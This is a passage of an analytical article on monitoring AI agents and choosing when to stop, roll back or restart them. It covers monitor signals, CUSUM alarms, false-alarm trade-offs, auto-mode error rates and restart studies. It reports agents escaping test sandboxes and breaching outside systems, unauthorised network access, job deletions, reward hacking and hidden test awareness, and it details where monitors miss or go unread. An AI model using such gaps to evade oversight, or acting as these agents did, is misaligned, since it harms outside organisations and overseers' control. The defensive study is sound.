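Accuracy is a weaker point because no instrument measures an agent's deviation as directly as a gauge measures a crack. The level of deviation at which harm occurs also varies widely between runs. An agent that misreads its scope may email customers 50 steps later, while another with the same misreading may never contact anyone. A threshold low enough to catch the harmful run will also interrupt the harmless one.

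De Jonge and colleagues also want companies to weigh the benefit of condition-based maintenance against its extra costs over the life of the equipment. For an agent, the main extra cost is often that of running a second model that reads everything the first one reads.

Khuntia, Zghal and colleagues (2023) simulated a century of replacements for about 16,000 instrument transformers owned by TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. These devices let meters and safety equipment measure the current and voltage in a power line. TenneT's existing plan replaced each transformer after 45 years. The alternative replaced those on the 110 and 150 kilovolt networks only when their estimated condition was poor, meaning at least a 20% chance of irreparable damage within seven years.

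These devices wear out, but the fitted curves imply that about 91% of the 110-kilovolt units and 96% of the 150-kilovolt units reach age 45 without failing, so replacing them by condition should save a great deal. In a simulation by Khuntia and colleagues, it did when staff were guaranteed. When staff were scarce, they found no significant difference between the plans and concluded that switching might not be worthwhile. Three of the seven authors worked for Cosmo Tech, which makes the simulation software.

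A likely explanation is that how soon a crew replaces a transformer depends on the length of the queue, whichever rule put the transformer there. Alarms about agents can also queue up. If a company runs 200 agents, each agent raises one alarm a day, and each alarm takes a person ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 33 hours a day. With two reviewers, the wait for most alarms would grow each day, and a plain cap might end a deviation sooner than a review would. Resetting automatically on each alarm would remove the queue, but the harness would then act on every false alarm.

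Industry's use of machine monitoring has also lagged behind the theory. Tinga (2025) writes in *Practical Application of Predictive Maintenance* that industry applies only a fraction of the methods researchers proposed in the past decade. De Jonge and Scarf reviewed more than 200 papers on maintenance models and found that few applied their models to a real case.

### What a monitor can read in an agent

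The operator has to choose a signal to monitor, because an agent has no vibration to measure. The simplest signal is the agent's actions. The harness receives every command before carrying it out, and can compare it with written rules, such as a ban on writing to archived records. In the migration example, that rule would have caught the first bad write. Such a check is fast and takes little compute, and a violation is unambiguous. But it may miss anything nobody declared in advance, as Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) point out in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*.

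A second model can assess deviations that no rule anticipates by comparing the transcript, including any written reasoning, with the instructions. An incident at OpenAI suggests how early such a monitor can raise an alarm. In July 2026, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that its monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The monitor was not running at the time. OpenAI was assessing its own tool after the fact, but its finding is good evidence that a readable sign existed well before the harm.

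An agent's written reasoning may become a less useful signal for monitors. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has similarly become harder to monitor. A monitor could still see the agent's actions, but it would have less warning if it relied on stated plans.

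Statistical measures look for changes in the pattern of an exchange without judging its content. One of the two that Hafez and colleagues propose asks how much each reply shapes the message that follows:

$$\varepsilon_A = 1 - \frac{H(S' \mid S, A)}{H(S' \mid S)}$$

Here $S$ is the message one side has received, $A$ is its reply, and $S'$ is the next message it receives. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $\varepsilon_A$ is 0 if knowing the reply removes no uncertainty about the next message and 1 if it removes all of it. A falling value could mean that the harness has dropped or garbled information between steps.

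When Hafez and colleagues swapped replies for ones from other turns, the measure fell by about 87% to 92%, so it responds to broken connections. But it needs long records, and only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a model gave a conclusive reading for the model's side. They did not test an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate, and they note that a system can stay coherent while doing the wrong task, as the migration agent did.

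A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in them. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating at the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

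*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for translating activations into sentences. One model describes an activation in words, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had internally registered that it was being tested but did not mention it.

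According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Better tools may still miss an agent that has sincerely misread its scope. An agent that cheats may represent internally that it is cheating, which a probe could detect, but one that has misread its scope may have no such representation, because the work looks correct from its context.

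Operators can combine these signals. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review, but warns that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

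### Slow drift and a single destructive command

A monitor works better than a schedule when a sign of trouble appears early enough to act before the harm, the sign is specific enough to trust, and the action the monitor triggers repairs the fault. Two cases test these conditions. In one, the portfolio agent gradually buys more shares that go against its goal. In the other, the migration agent wrongly concludes that the copying is finished and deletes the old database.

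Slow drift often doesn't show in any single step. One purchase of an oil company's shares can be reasonable even when twenty in a row are not, so a monitor that judges each action separately could approve them all. To catch the drift, the monitor has to compare a long stretch of the run with the original instructions. In the deletion case, the whole deviation is in one command, and the steps before it may look normal unless the agent wrote down its plan.

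Whether the sign comes before the harm depends on how the harm builds up. Most of the drifting agent's damage comes after its first bad purchase, so an alarm after five purchases is still useful. With the deletion, the sign and the harm are almost simultaneous, because the only gap is the fraction of a second the harness normally takes to carry out the model's output.

A harness can lengthen that gap, which an engineer cannot do with a bearing, by holding the deletion until a rule, a second model or a person approves it. The operator can make the delay as long as they like, but the agent stalls while it waits, so this suits a short list of commands that are hard to undo. Refusing the command prevents the harm, but a reset may still be sensible afterwards because the mistaken belief that the copying is finished remains in the context.

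Specificity is harder to achieve for drift. An agent told to cut emissions might sell a wind-power company because the company is failing, and a monitor that only counts green holdings would flag the sale as drift. A second model given the instructions and the news could distinguish the sale from drift, though not every time. For destructive commands, specificity depends mostly on how the rule is worded. Coding agents often delete temporary files, so a ban on all deletions would cause many false alarms, but a ban on deleting a production database would rarely block legitimate work.

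The last condition is that the reset repairs the fault. De Jonge and Scarf distinguish a perfect repair, which makes a machine as good as new, from a minimal one, which gets it running again but leaves it as likely to fail as before. They also allow for repairs that leave the machine worse. Resetting the drifting agent could be close to a perfect repair if the new context includes an instruction to sell the shares it should not have bought. If the new context instead includes the old agent's notes, and these describe the purchases as the strategy, the repair is minimal at best.

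If the deletion has already gone through, the harness has to restore the database from a checkpoint. Restoring it is not enough if an ambiguous progress report in the files made the copying look complete, so the operator should also correct the report before restarting the agent.

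## Detection delay, false alarms and missed deviations

An agent that is working correctly sometimes looks as though it is deviating. It might open a file it turns out not to need, or run a command whose purpose becomes clear only two steps later. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first odd step will often be wrong, but waiting for more evidence lets a real deviation continue. For a given check, an operator can shorten the detection delay only by accepting more false alarms.

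Suppose a check flags 5% of normal steps and 30% of the steps an agent takes while deviating. If the harness treats every flag as an alarm, it catches a deviation after about three steps on average. It also raises a false alarm about every 20 normal steps, or about 100 times in the 2,000-step migration, and most operators would soon switch the monitor off.

### Adding up weak evidence

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published a better rule in 1954. Engineers call it CUSUM, for "cumulative sum", and use it to notice when a process has changed. The monitor keeps a running score $W$, which starts at zero, and updates it after every step:

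$$W_n = \max\left(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_n)}{p_0(x_n)}\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is the result of the check at step $n$ (a flag or no flag), $p_1$ is the probability of that result during a deviation, and $p_0$ is its probability in normal work. A flag is six times as likely during a deviation, so it adds $\ln 6$, or 1.79, to the score. A clean step is less likely during a deviation (0.70 against 0.95), so it subtracts 0.31. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a level the operator has chosen. Without the floor at zero, a thousand clean steps would push the score far below zero, and a later deviation would have to bring it back up before it could trigger an alarm.

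The ratio of the two amounts is almost exactly six to one, so a harness could add 6 points for a flag and subtract 1 for a clean step. Six clean steps then cancel a single stray flag. Suppose the alarm level is 16 and a deviation begins when the score is zero. If the check flags steps 1, 4, 8 and 10, the score at those steps is 6, 10, 13 and 18, so the alarm goes off at step 10.

In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden worked out roughly how long this takes when false alarms are rare:

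$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{I}, \qquad I = 0.30 \times 1.792 - 0.70 \times 0.305 \approx 0.324$$

Here $\gamma$ is the mean number of steps between false alarms, and $I$, the information gained per deviated step, is the average amount such a step adds to the score. The delay is the average in the worst case, when the score is at zero as the deviation begins. Lorden also showed that no rule with the same $\gamma$ can detect the deviation much sooner in that case. The formula gives a delay of about 21 steps for one false alarm per 1,000 steps, and about 28 for one per 10,000.

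The formula leaves out a constant, and in this example it errs on the slow side. An exact calculation with the whole-number scores gives shorter delays:

| Rule | Mean steps between false alarms | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Any single flag | 20 | 3 steps |
| CUSUM, alarm at 16 points | 1,000 | 14 steps |
| CUSUM, alarm at 24 points | 11,000 | 21 steps |

The formula does correctly predict how much delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds about seven steps of delay, whether the starting rate is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000. That trade is usually worthwhile, but not always. Under the assumptions used earlier for the run-length cap (ten steps of work lost per reset, an onset every thousand steps, two steps lost per deviating step), raising the alarm threshold from 16 points to 24 saves about 0.009 steps of needless resets per step run but adds about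 0.015 steps of loss from longer deviations.

A better check helps more than any choice of alarm level. If the check flagged 60% of deviated steps instead of 30%, and still flagged 5% of normal steps, $I$ would rise to about 1.14 and the formula's delay for one false alarm per 1,000 steps would fall from 21 steps to six.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the operator knows how often a deviation produces flags. A subtle deviation might produce a flag on only 15% of steps. The score then barely climbs, because the clean steps subtract nearly as much as the flags add, and the 16-point rule needs about 49 steps on average instead of 14. By then, the agent in the migration example would usually have emailed the customers or be about to.

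CUSUM also assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next. An agent rerunning a harmless but odd-looking test may draw a flag every time, and three flags within five steps are enough for an alarm at 16 points. In practice, false alarms will therefore be more frequent than in the table and will cluster in particular runs. An operator can check this by running the monitor over old transcripts that people have judged sound.

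### One chance to catch a command

Accumulating evidence helps a monitor only when the deviation lasts. The monitor has one chance to catch a command that deletes a database, before the harness runs it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that Anthropic built into Claude Code to review commands before they run. In auto mode, a second model, instead of the user, approves or blocks commands that could do damage. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without approval.

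The check has two stages, and their error rates show the trade-off between false alarms and missed deviations in a product. The first stage, a fast filter tuned to err towards blocking, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. When the model reasoned again about the actions the filter flagged, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%, but the miss rate rose to 17%. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees but misses on only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

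If each checked action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 200 checked actions is $1 - 0.996^{200}$, or 55%. Resetting the agent at every alarm would therefore interrupt more than half of such runs unnecessarily. Auto mode instead returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

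The chance of a miss grows with the number of attempts. An agent that tries three dangerous actions, each with a 17% chance of going undetected, has a 43% chance of completing at least one. This figure assumes that misses are independent, which is doubtful, since a check that misses one action may well miss the next one like it.

The harness stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session and hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. The three-in-a-row limit resembles CUSUM in that an approved action resets the count, whereas the limit of 20 counts every refusal in the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 checked actions on average, and an agent working for days could well take that many. An operator running jobs that long would do better with a count that decays.

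Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures comparing auto mode with human reviewers. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission prompt per session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

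Those testers were not working on their own code and risked nothing, so a careful owner of a production database would probably do better. But the decline over a session is a problem for any plan that has a person approve every step of a long run. It also makes the fallback to a human weaker than it looks, although after three refusals in a row the user at least knows that something needs attention.

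How well a check performs depends heavily on what it is tested on. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in real coding sessions for Anthropic, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a much harder stress test, which used 253 actions from scenarios that varied in risk and in how far an action's effects reached. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. That account is second-hand, and another Claude model did much of the grading. Even so, an operator can't assume that a published figure such as 17% or 7% applies to a different kind of work.

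### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if deviations are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of actions that are dangerous, $s$ the share of those the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The probability that a given alarm is real is then

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Auto mode's original figures give a detection rate of $s = 0.83$ and a false alarm rate of $f = 0.004$. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about 17% of alarms are real. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, only about 2% are real, or one in 50. As agents behave better, a smaller share of alarms are real, and reviewers are more tempted to approve flagged actions without checking them.

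Anthropic faced an extreme version of this problem when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models, wrongly connected to the open internet, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%, all of which Claude then reviewed. The search found four incidents of that severity, which Anthropic already knew about. The first-stage flags marked only possible internet access, so the other flags were not all errors, but Claude had to review an average of 2.3 million transcripts for each incident.

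Companies handle such volumes by filtering alarms before a person sees them, but the filters can discard real ones. In an April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its main transcript monitor flagged about 1% of internal traffic. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about one exchange in 2,000, and then passed around 30 summaries a week to a researcher. Anthropic added five transcripts from an exercise to a day's traffic, and four passed every stage. This is a good way to test the system because it measures the whole chain, but with only five cases, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 40% to above 95%.

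In the same pipeline, the monitor flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster, but neither incident reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks the second stage was too focused on the most serious kinds of risk. An operator who measured only how often the monitor raised a flag would have counted both as successes.

Long runs can also make a monitor less sensitive. On one difficult benchmark, Anthropic's monitor caught 87% of bad transcripts, but only 63% when 200,000 tokens of harmless work came first. The benchmark had only 20 cases, each run three times, but a loss of sensitivity over long runs would make slow drift harder to catch.

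### From the alarm to a stopped agent

Detection delay ends at the alarm, but the deviation continues until something stops the agent. Between the onset and the stop, evidence has to accumulate, the monitor has to score the latest steps, the alarm may sit in a queue, a person may have to review it, and a person or an automated system has to end the run. Shortening one of these waits helps little if another is much longer.

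OpenAI said in March 2026 that more severe alarms about its internal coding agents went to human review within 30 minutes. An agent that takes a step every 20 seconds can take 90 steps in that time. The migration agent emailed the wrong customers 50 steps after the onset, so a review that began after half an hour would have been too late to prevent the emails.

The longest delay can come after a person has started reviewing the flagged behaviour. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI incident report that gives a rare breakdown of response times. The monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A monitor twice as fast would have saved about seven minutes out of nearly three hours. One incident can't establish what is typical, but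 this one shows why operators should time every step from the behaviour to the shutdown.

A harness can remove most of the harm from those later waits by pausing the agent at the alarm, so that it sits idle during the review instead of deviating further. Whether this is practical depends on the false alarm rate. If a false alarm occurs every 1,000 steps, each step takes 20 seconds and each review takes ten minutes, the agent loses about 3% of its time. If the harness paused on every flag, the agent would work for under seven minutes between ten-minute pauses.

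When alarms queue for review, a slower monitor can stop agents sooner. For example, 100 such agents together run 18,000 steps an hour. With the alarm threshold at 16 points, they produce 18 false alarms an hour, enough to fully occupy three reviewers, so any real alarm makes the queue grow. At 24 points, there are fewer than two false alarms an hour, and a single reviewer could start on most alarms within a few minutes. The higher threshold delays each real alarm by about two and a half minutes but shortens the wait for review by far more.

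### Runs the monitor never reads

These calculations apply only to monitored runs. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems and their risks, later estimated that only about 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR's estimate covers agents of every kind running on models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, so it does not contradict OpenAI's figure for coding traffic. That wider range of agents also makes it more useful to an operator. If 10% of runs go unmonitored, even a perfect monitor can catch no more than 90% of deviations.

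Sampling is a less serious gap and mostly delays detection. In April, Anthropic's main monitor read a quarter of the exchanges in which its most common agents took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Each exchange includes the earlier conversation, so a monitor can find an old mistake in a new sample. If sampling is random, the average wait for the next sample is four exchanges at 25% and 500 at 0.2%. Many runs end before then, and anything the monitor finds after a run ends can help an investigation but comes too late for a reset.

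Without monitoring, the first sign of a deviation may be the damage it causes. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, recounts a case in which an employee gave an open-ended task to an unmonitored agent. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive cluster, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

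Gaps in coverage can hide a deviation for months. Anthropic's first search for the unauthorised access incidents examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that incident in August while gathering material for METR. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company says it has expanded its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

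Outsiders can look for such gaps too, but what they find depends on their access. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, though Anthropic reported in April that none was as severe as those it already knew about. METR's October review of the company's August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers call it relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but the reviewers write that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. This kind of review can test a company's reasoning, but it cannot find deviations in runs that nobody read, so a long period without alarms is reassuring only to the extent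 of the monitor's coverage.

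## The task progress a reset discards

Suppose the company in the migration example allows its agent 2,500 steps for the 2,000-step job. The monitor raises a correct alarm at step 970, and the harness responds with a clean restart. The new attempt needs 2,000 steps but has only 1,530 left, so it cannot finish. A rollback to step 900 would have left 1,100 steps of work, which fits within the remaining budget.

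### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, derive an equation for the effect of restarting a run when the monitor raises an alarm. For a given task and a point in the run where the agent is still working, let $q$ be the probability that the run succeeds if the harness does not restart it, and $p$ the probability that a clean restart succeeds within the remaining budget. The monitor flags a share $\tau$ of the runs that would fail and a share $\phi$ of the runs that would succeed.

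A restart can change the result in two ways. It gains a success when the run would have failed, the monitor flags it and the replacement succeeds, which has probability $(1-q)\tau p$. It loses a success when the run would have succeeded, the monitor flags it anyway and the replacement fails, which has probability $q\phi(1-p)$. The change in the success rate, compared with never restarting, is therefore

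$$G = (1-q)\,\tau p - q\phi(1-p)$$

Suppose half of all runs would succeed, and the monitor is right about 90% of those that would succeed and 90% of those that would fail. Then $q = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.9$ and $\phi = 0.1$, and the equation reduces to $G = 0.5p - 0.05$. With this monitor, restarting lowers the success rate by five points if the replacement never succeeds, because it ends some good runs and rescues no bad ones. If the replacement succeeds 10% of the time, restarting leaves the success rate unchanged, and if it succeeds 80% of the time, restarting adds 35 points.

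The break-even point has a simple meaning. Restarting helps when

$$p > \frac{q\phi}{(1-q)\tau + q\phi}$$

and the right-hand side is the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded, which is one in ten here. The operator is really comparing two chances of success, the flagged run's and the replacement's. Even a perfect monitor cannot gain more than $(1-q)p$. If replacements always fail, spotting every doomed run saves tokens but rescues nothing.

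The equation assumes that the alarm uses none of the budget and that, for a given task, the replacement's result does not depend on how the first attempt was going. An operator can avoid both assumptions by counting rescued and lost runs directly, as Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) did in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. Its AUROC, the chance that it rated a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, was 0.94 (0.5 is guessing). When the model predicted failure, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the context.

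On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the rollbacks cut one model's success rate from 64% to 38%, while another model stayed at about 70%. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to answer correctly. Undoing one action discards very little work, so most of the drop must have come from how the agent reacted. Vasudev and colleagues found that one rollback could make an agent abandon a correct answer and start searching unnecessarily, which set off further interventions.

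They recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the intervention. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the intervention rescued about 12% of failures and turned about 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, the intervention helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. This agent failed about 89% of the time, and in the full test the best version of the intervention raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. The 56% is a rough estimate because it comes from very few successes, but the pilot correctly predicted a small gain.

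### A cutoff that suited one model

Jain and Vedam also ran coding agents 194 times on 19 issues in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. They began with seven issues and two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model had five attempts per issue, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From these records, they calculated what would have happened if the harness had restarted every attempt still unfinished after 16 calls, keeping the total limit at 30.

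For Luna, the cutoff raised the success rate by 2.29 points, from 82.9% to 85.1%. For DeepSeek, it lowered the rate by 42.29 points, from 68.6% to 26.3%, because DeepSeek took longer. On four of the seven issues, its earliest success came at call 19 or later, and an agent that restarts at call 16 of 30 never has that many calls in a single attempt.

Luna's gain came from a single attempt. By call 16, only six of Luna's attempts were still running. Five were on an issue it never solved, and the sixth was on an issue it usually solved within nine calls, so a fresh attempt would probably have worked. The gain disappeared on 12 new issues. On every attempt, Luna solved seven of them before the cutoff applied. It succeeded only once in 25 attempts at the other five, at call 23, and the cutoff would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, Luna scored 68.2% with the cutoff and 68.4% without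 it.

Jain and Vedam then checked whether their records could justify restarting on any particular issue. For each issue and model, they compared restarting with continuing at six points in the run. At least one attempt was still running in 103 of these comparisons, and the evidence wasn't strong enough to certify either choice in any of them. This was almost inevitable with five attempts per issue, because their strict method guards against errors across all the comparisons at once and requires 90 failures in a row to show that an action succeeds less than 10% of the time. The DeepSeek loss is much better supported because it combines seven issues, and its 95% interval runs from an 18-point loss to a 69-point loss.

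One of their experiments tested a reset that kept the files. They chose four hard issues on which agents often ended in a series of badly formatted tool requests. After three such requests in a row, the harness discarded the conversation and started a fresh context with the original issue and a short list of changed files. Agents solved the issue in none of 20 attempts with this reset and one of 20 without it, and the attempts with the reset cost 57% more on average. This suggests that a cluttered conversation was not the main obstacle, although the kept files may have carried earlier mistakes into the new context. A difference of one success is not evidence that resets do harm. Formatting errors ended 90% of runs without the reset and none with it, so an operator who tracked only those errors would have judged the reset a success.

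Restarting an agent whose run has already ended loses no work in progress. With 60 calls available, one long attempt at each of these issues succeeded 5% of the time. Restarting whenever an attempt collapsed raised that to 9%, and restarting on a schedule every 30 calls did no better.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can predict failure well without using any information about the individual run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software issues. An agent solved one in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that rates every attempt at the second issue as risky, without reading any of them, gets an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same issue, it does no better than chance.

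Such a predictor can help an operator decide which tasks to attempt, but it cannot tell a harness which attempt to stop. If the monitor flags good and bad attempts at a task equally often, then $\tau = \phi$, and Jain and Vedam's equation becomes

$$G = \tau(p - q)$$

The result then depends only on whether a replacement is more likely to succeed than the attempt already under way. A replacement usually isn't, because it has less budget and has to repeat work.

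Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tried to predict the results of 147,002 recorded coding-agent runs from the first 20,000 tokens of each run. The runs covered four combinations of model and harness. By that point, in the largest dataset, 88% of the agents still working had run tests and 33% had edited code. The predictors ranked attempts at the same task no better than chance. One of them was a small language model trained on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task.

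They then used the records to simulate restarts at 20,000 tokens, with the original attempt and its replacement sharing one token limit. They tried 224 settings, varying the limit, how readily the harness restarted, and whether it followed the predictor or chose at random. In 216 of them, continuing did at least as well as restarting on both success and cost, and better on at least one. Seven of the other eight were exact ties. In the last, restarting raised the success rate by 0.003 percentage points and cost slightly more.

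In half of those settings, a restart had very little chance of succeeding because the limits were so tight that at least 91% of runs needed more tokens than the replacement would have had. The looser limits are a fairer test, and under them continuing beat restarting in 111 of 112 settings. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, SWE-agent running Qwen3.5 solved 28.7% of the tasks by continuing and 20.7% when the lower-scoring half of the runs were restarted. Restarting also used slightly more tokens because the new agent had to explore the code again.

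The predictor beat random restarts in some settings, by up to two points. Srinivasan and colleagues traced nearly all of that gain to which tasks it interrupted. The predictor mostly stopped attempts at hard tasks, which were unlikely to succeed anyway, while random restarts also stopped attempts at easy ones. A developer who compared a monitor only with random restarts could conclude that it worked, even though the agent would have solved more tasks without it.

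Waiting longer gives the monitor more evidence but leaves less budget for the replacement run. In the largest dataset, the score for ranking attempts at the same task rose from about 0.50 at 20,000 tokens to 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of runs were still going. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that stopping runs early increases the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only once the score reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55, and reading the model's internal activations did not help much. The two studies share an author and a dataset of about 67,000 runs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be.

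### Restarting with the old edits on offer

The controller in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* gets better results by discarding less. After an alarm, the new agent starts with an empty context and the original files, but the harness gives it the code changes from the stopped attempt, which it can inspect, apply or ignore. Its instructions include a warning that the changes may be wrong. The new agent also gets a full new budget instead of what was left from the first attempt.

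With the model Qwen3.6-27B and a monitor set to tolerate many false alarms, this raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8% over 500 runs. A clean restart after the same alarms reached only 66.8%. The monitor stopped 39% of the runs, 114 that would have failed and 80 that would have succeeded:

| Response to the alarm | Failures rescued, of 114 | Successes lost, of 80 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
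| Clean restart | 23 | 22 | +1 |
| Restart with the old edits on offer | 33 | 7 | +26 |

Fifteen of the 25 extra successes came from false alarms, in which the monitor stopped a good run. The new agent could usually recover the work in these cases. Keeping the edits makes a mediocre monitor more useful because each false alarm does less harm.

Even with a full budget, the clean restarts produced a net gain of only one run in 500. Replacements succeeded only 20% of the time after a correct alarm and about 72% after a false one. The doomed runs were mostly on hard issues, which a second attempt was also likely to fail. An operator who assumed that every replacement would succeed at the model's usual rate of 66.6% would have expected to rescue 76 runs and lose 27, a gain of about ten points. A monitor that recognised only hard issues would produce no net change on average if every replacement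 had a full budget, and the actual result was close to that. Jain and Vedam apply their equation to one task at a time because some tasks are harder than others.

Restarting with the edits gave the better result but used 44% more tokens than running each task once, compared with 18% more for clean restarts. Part of the difference in token use arises because the harness lets the stopped agent finish its current edits before copying them. When the harness copied them immediately, it lost 15 of the 80 good runs instead of seven. With two other models, restarting with the edits raised success by 3.8 and 3.0 points, compared with 1.6 and 1.4 for clean restarts. The advantage of keeping the edits is statistically significant across all three models, but not for either of these two models alone.

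These figures are consistent with the results of Srinivasan and colleagues, who made the original attempt and its replacement share one budget and carried nothing over. An operator who restarts from scratch within a fixed budget should expect similar results. If the operator can run a second full attempt and give it the first one's edits, there is reason to expect a gain, at least on coding tasks with a model like Qwen3.6-27B.

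### Luby's schedule

If an operator knows how long successful attempts usually take, choosing a restart time is straightforward. In 1993, Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a schedule for operators who don't know this. It limits successive attempts to 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, multiplied by a chosen unit. The schedule grows by repeating the whole sequence so far and then adding an attempt twice as long as the longest one yet. Most attempts are short, in case success tends to come quickly, but longer ones keep appearing in case it doesn't.

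Someone who knew exactly how attempt lengths vary could pick the best fixed cutoff and succeed after $\ell^{*}$ steps on average. Without that knowledge, Luby's schedule needs at most on the order of $\ell^{*} \log \ell^{*}$ steps, whatever the task. The proof of this bound assumes that attempts are independent, restarts add no steps, there is no deadline, and success can be recognised reliably.

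In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) tested the schedule on a search in which a language model wrote and refined programs for controlling a steel mill. They used the records of 52 searches to simulate how long the schedule would take to find a program that reached a target score. With a unit of five iterations, it took 1.1 to 1.8 times as long as the best cutoff for that target. With a unit of one, it took up to 2.8 times as long, because it spent too much time on attempts that were too short. These slowdowns are modest for a search that can run as long as necessary and whose best cutoff is unknown.

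The guarantee does not ensure an improvement over never restarting, as *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) points out. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) gives the example of a program that always takes the same time. If a job always takes ten steps and the unit is one step, the schedule spends 64 steps on attempts that are too short before its first 16-step attempt, and finishes the job at step 74.

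Restarts work less well under a deadline. In Jain and Vedam's replays with 30 calls, Luna succeeded 83% of the time without restarts and between 46% and 67% of the time under the Luby schedules they tried. DeepSeek never succeeded under those schedules, because no stretch between restarts was long enough to fit even its shortest recorded success. The schedules also do nothing about a deviation that lets the agent finish its job, because a harness that waits for success will accept that run.

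### Counting the harm a reset avoids

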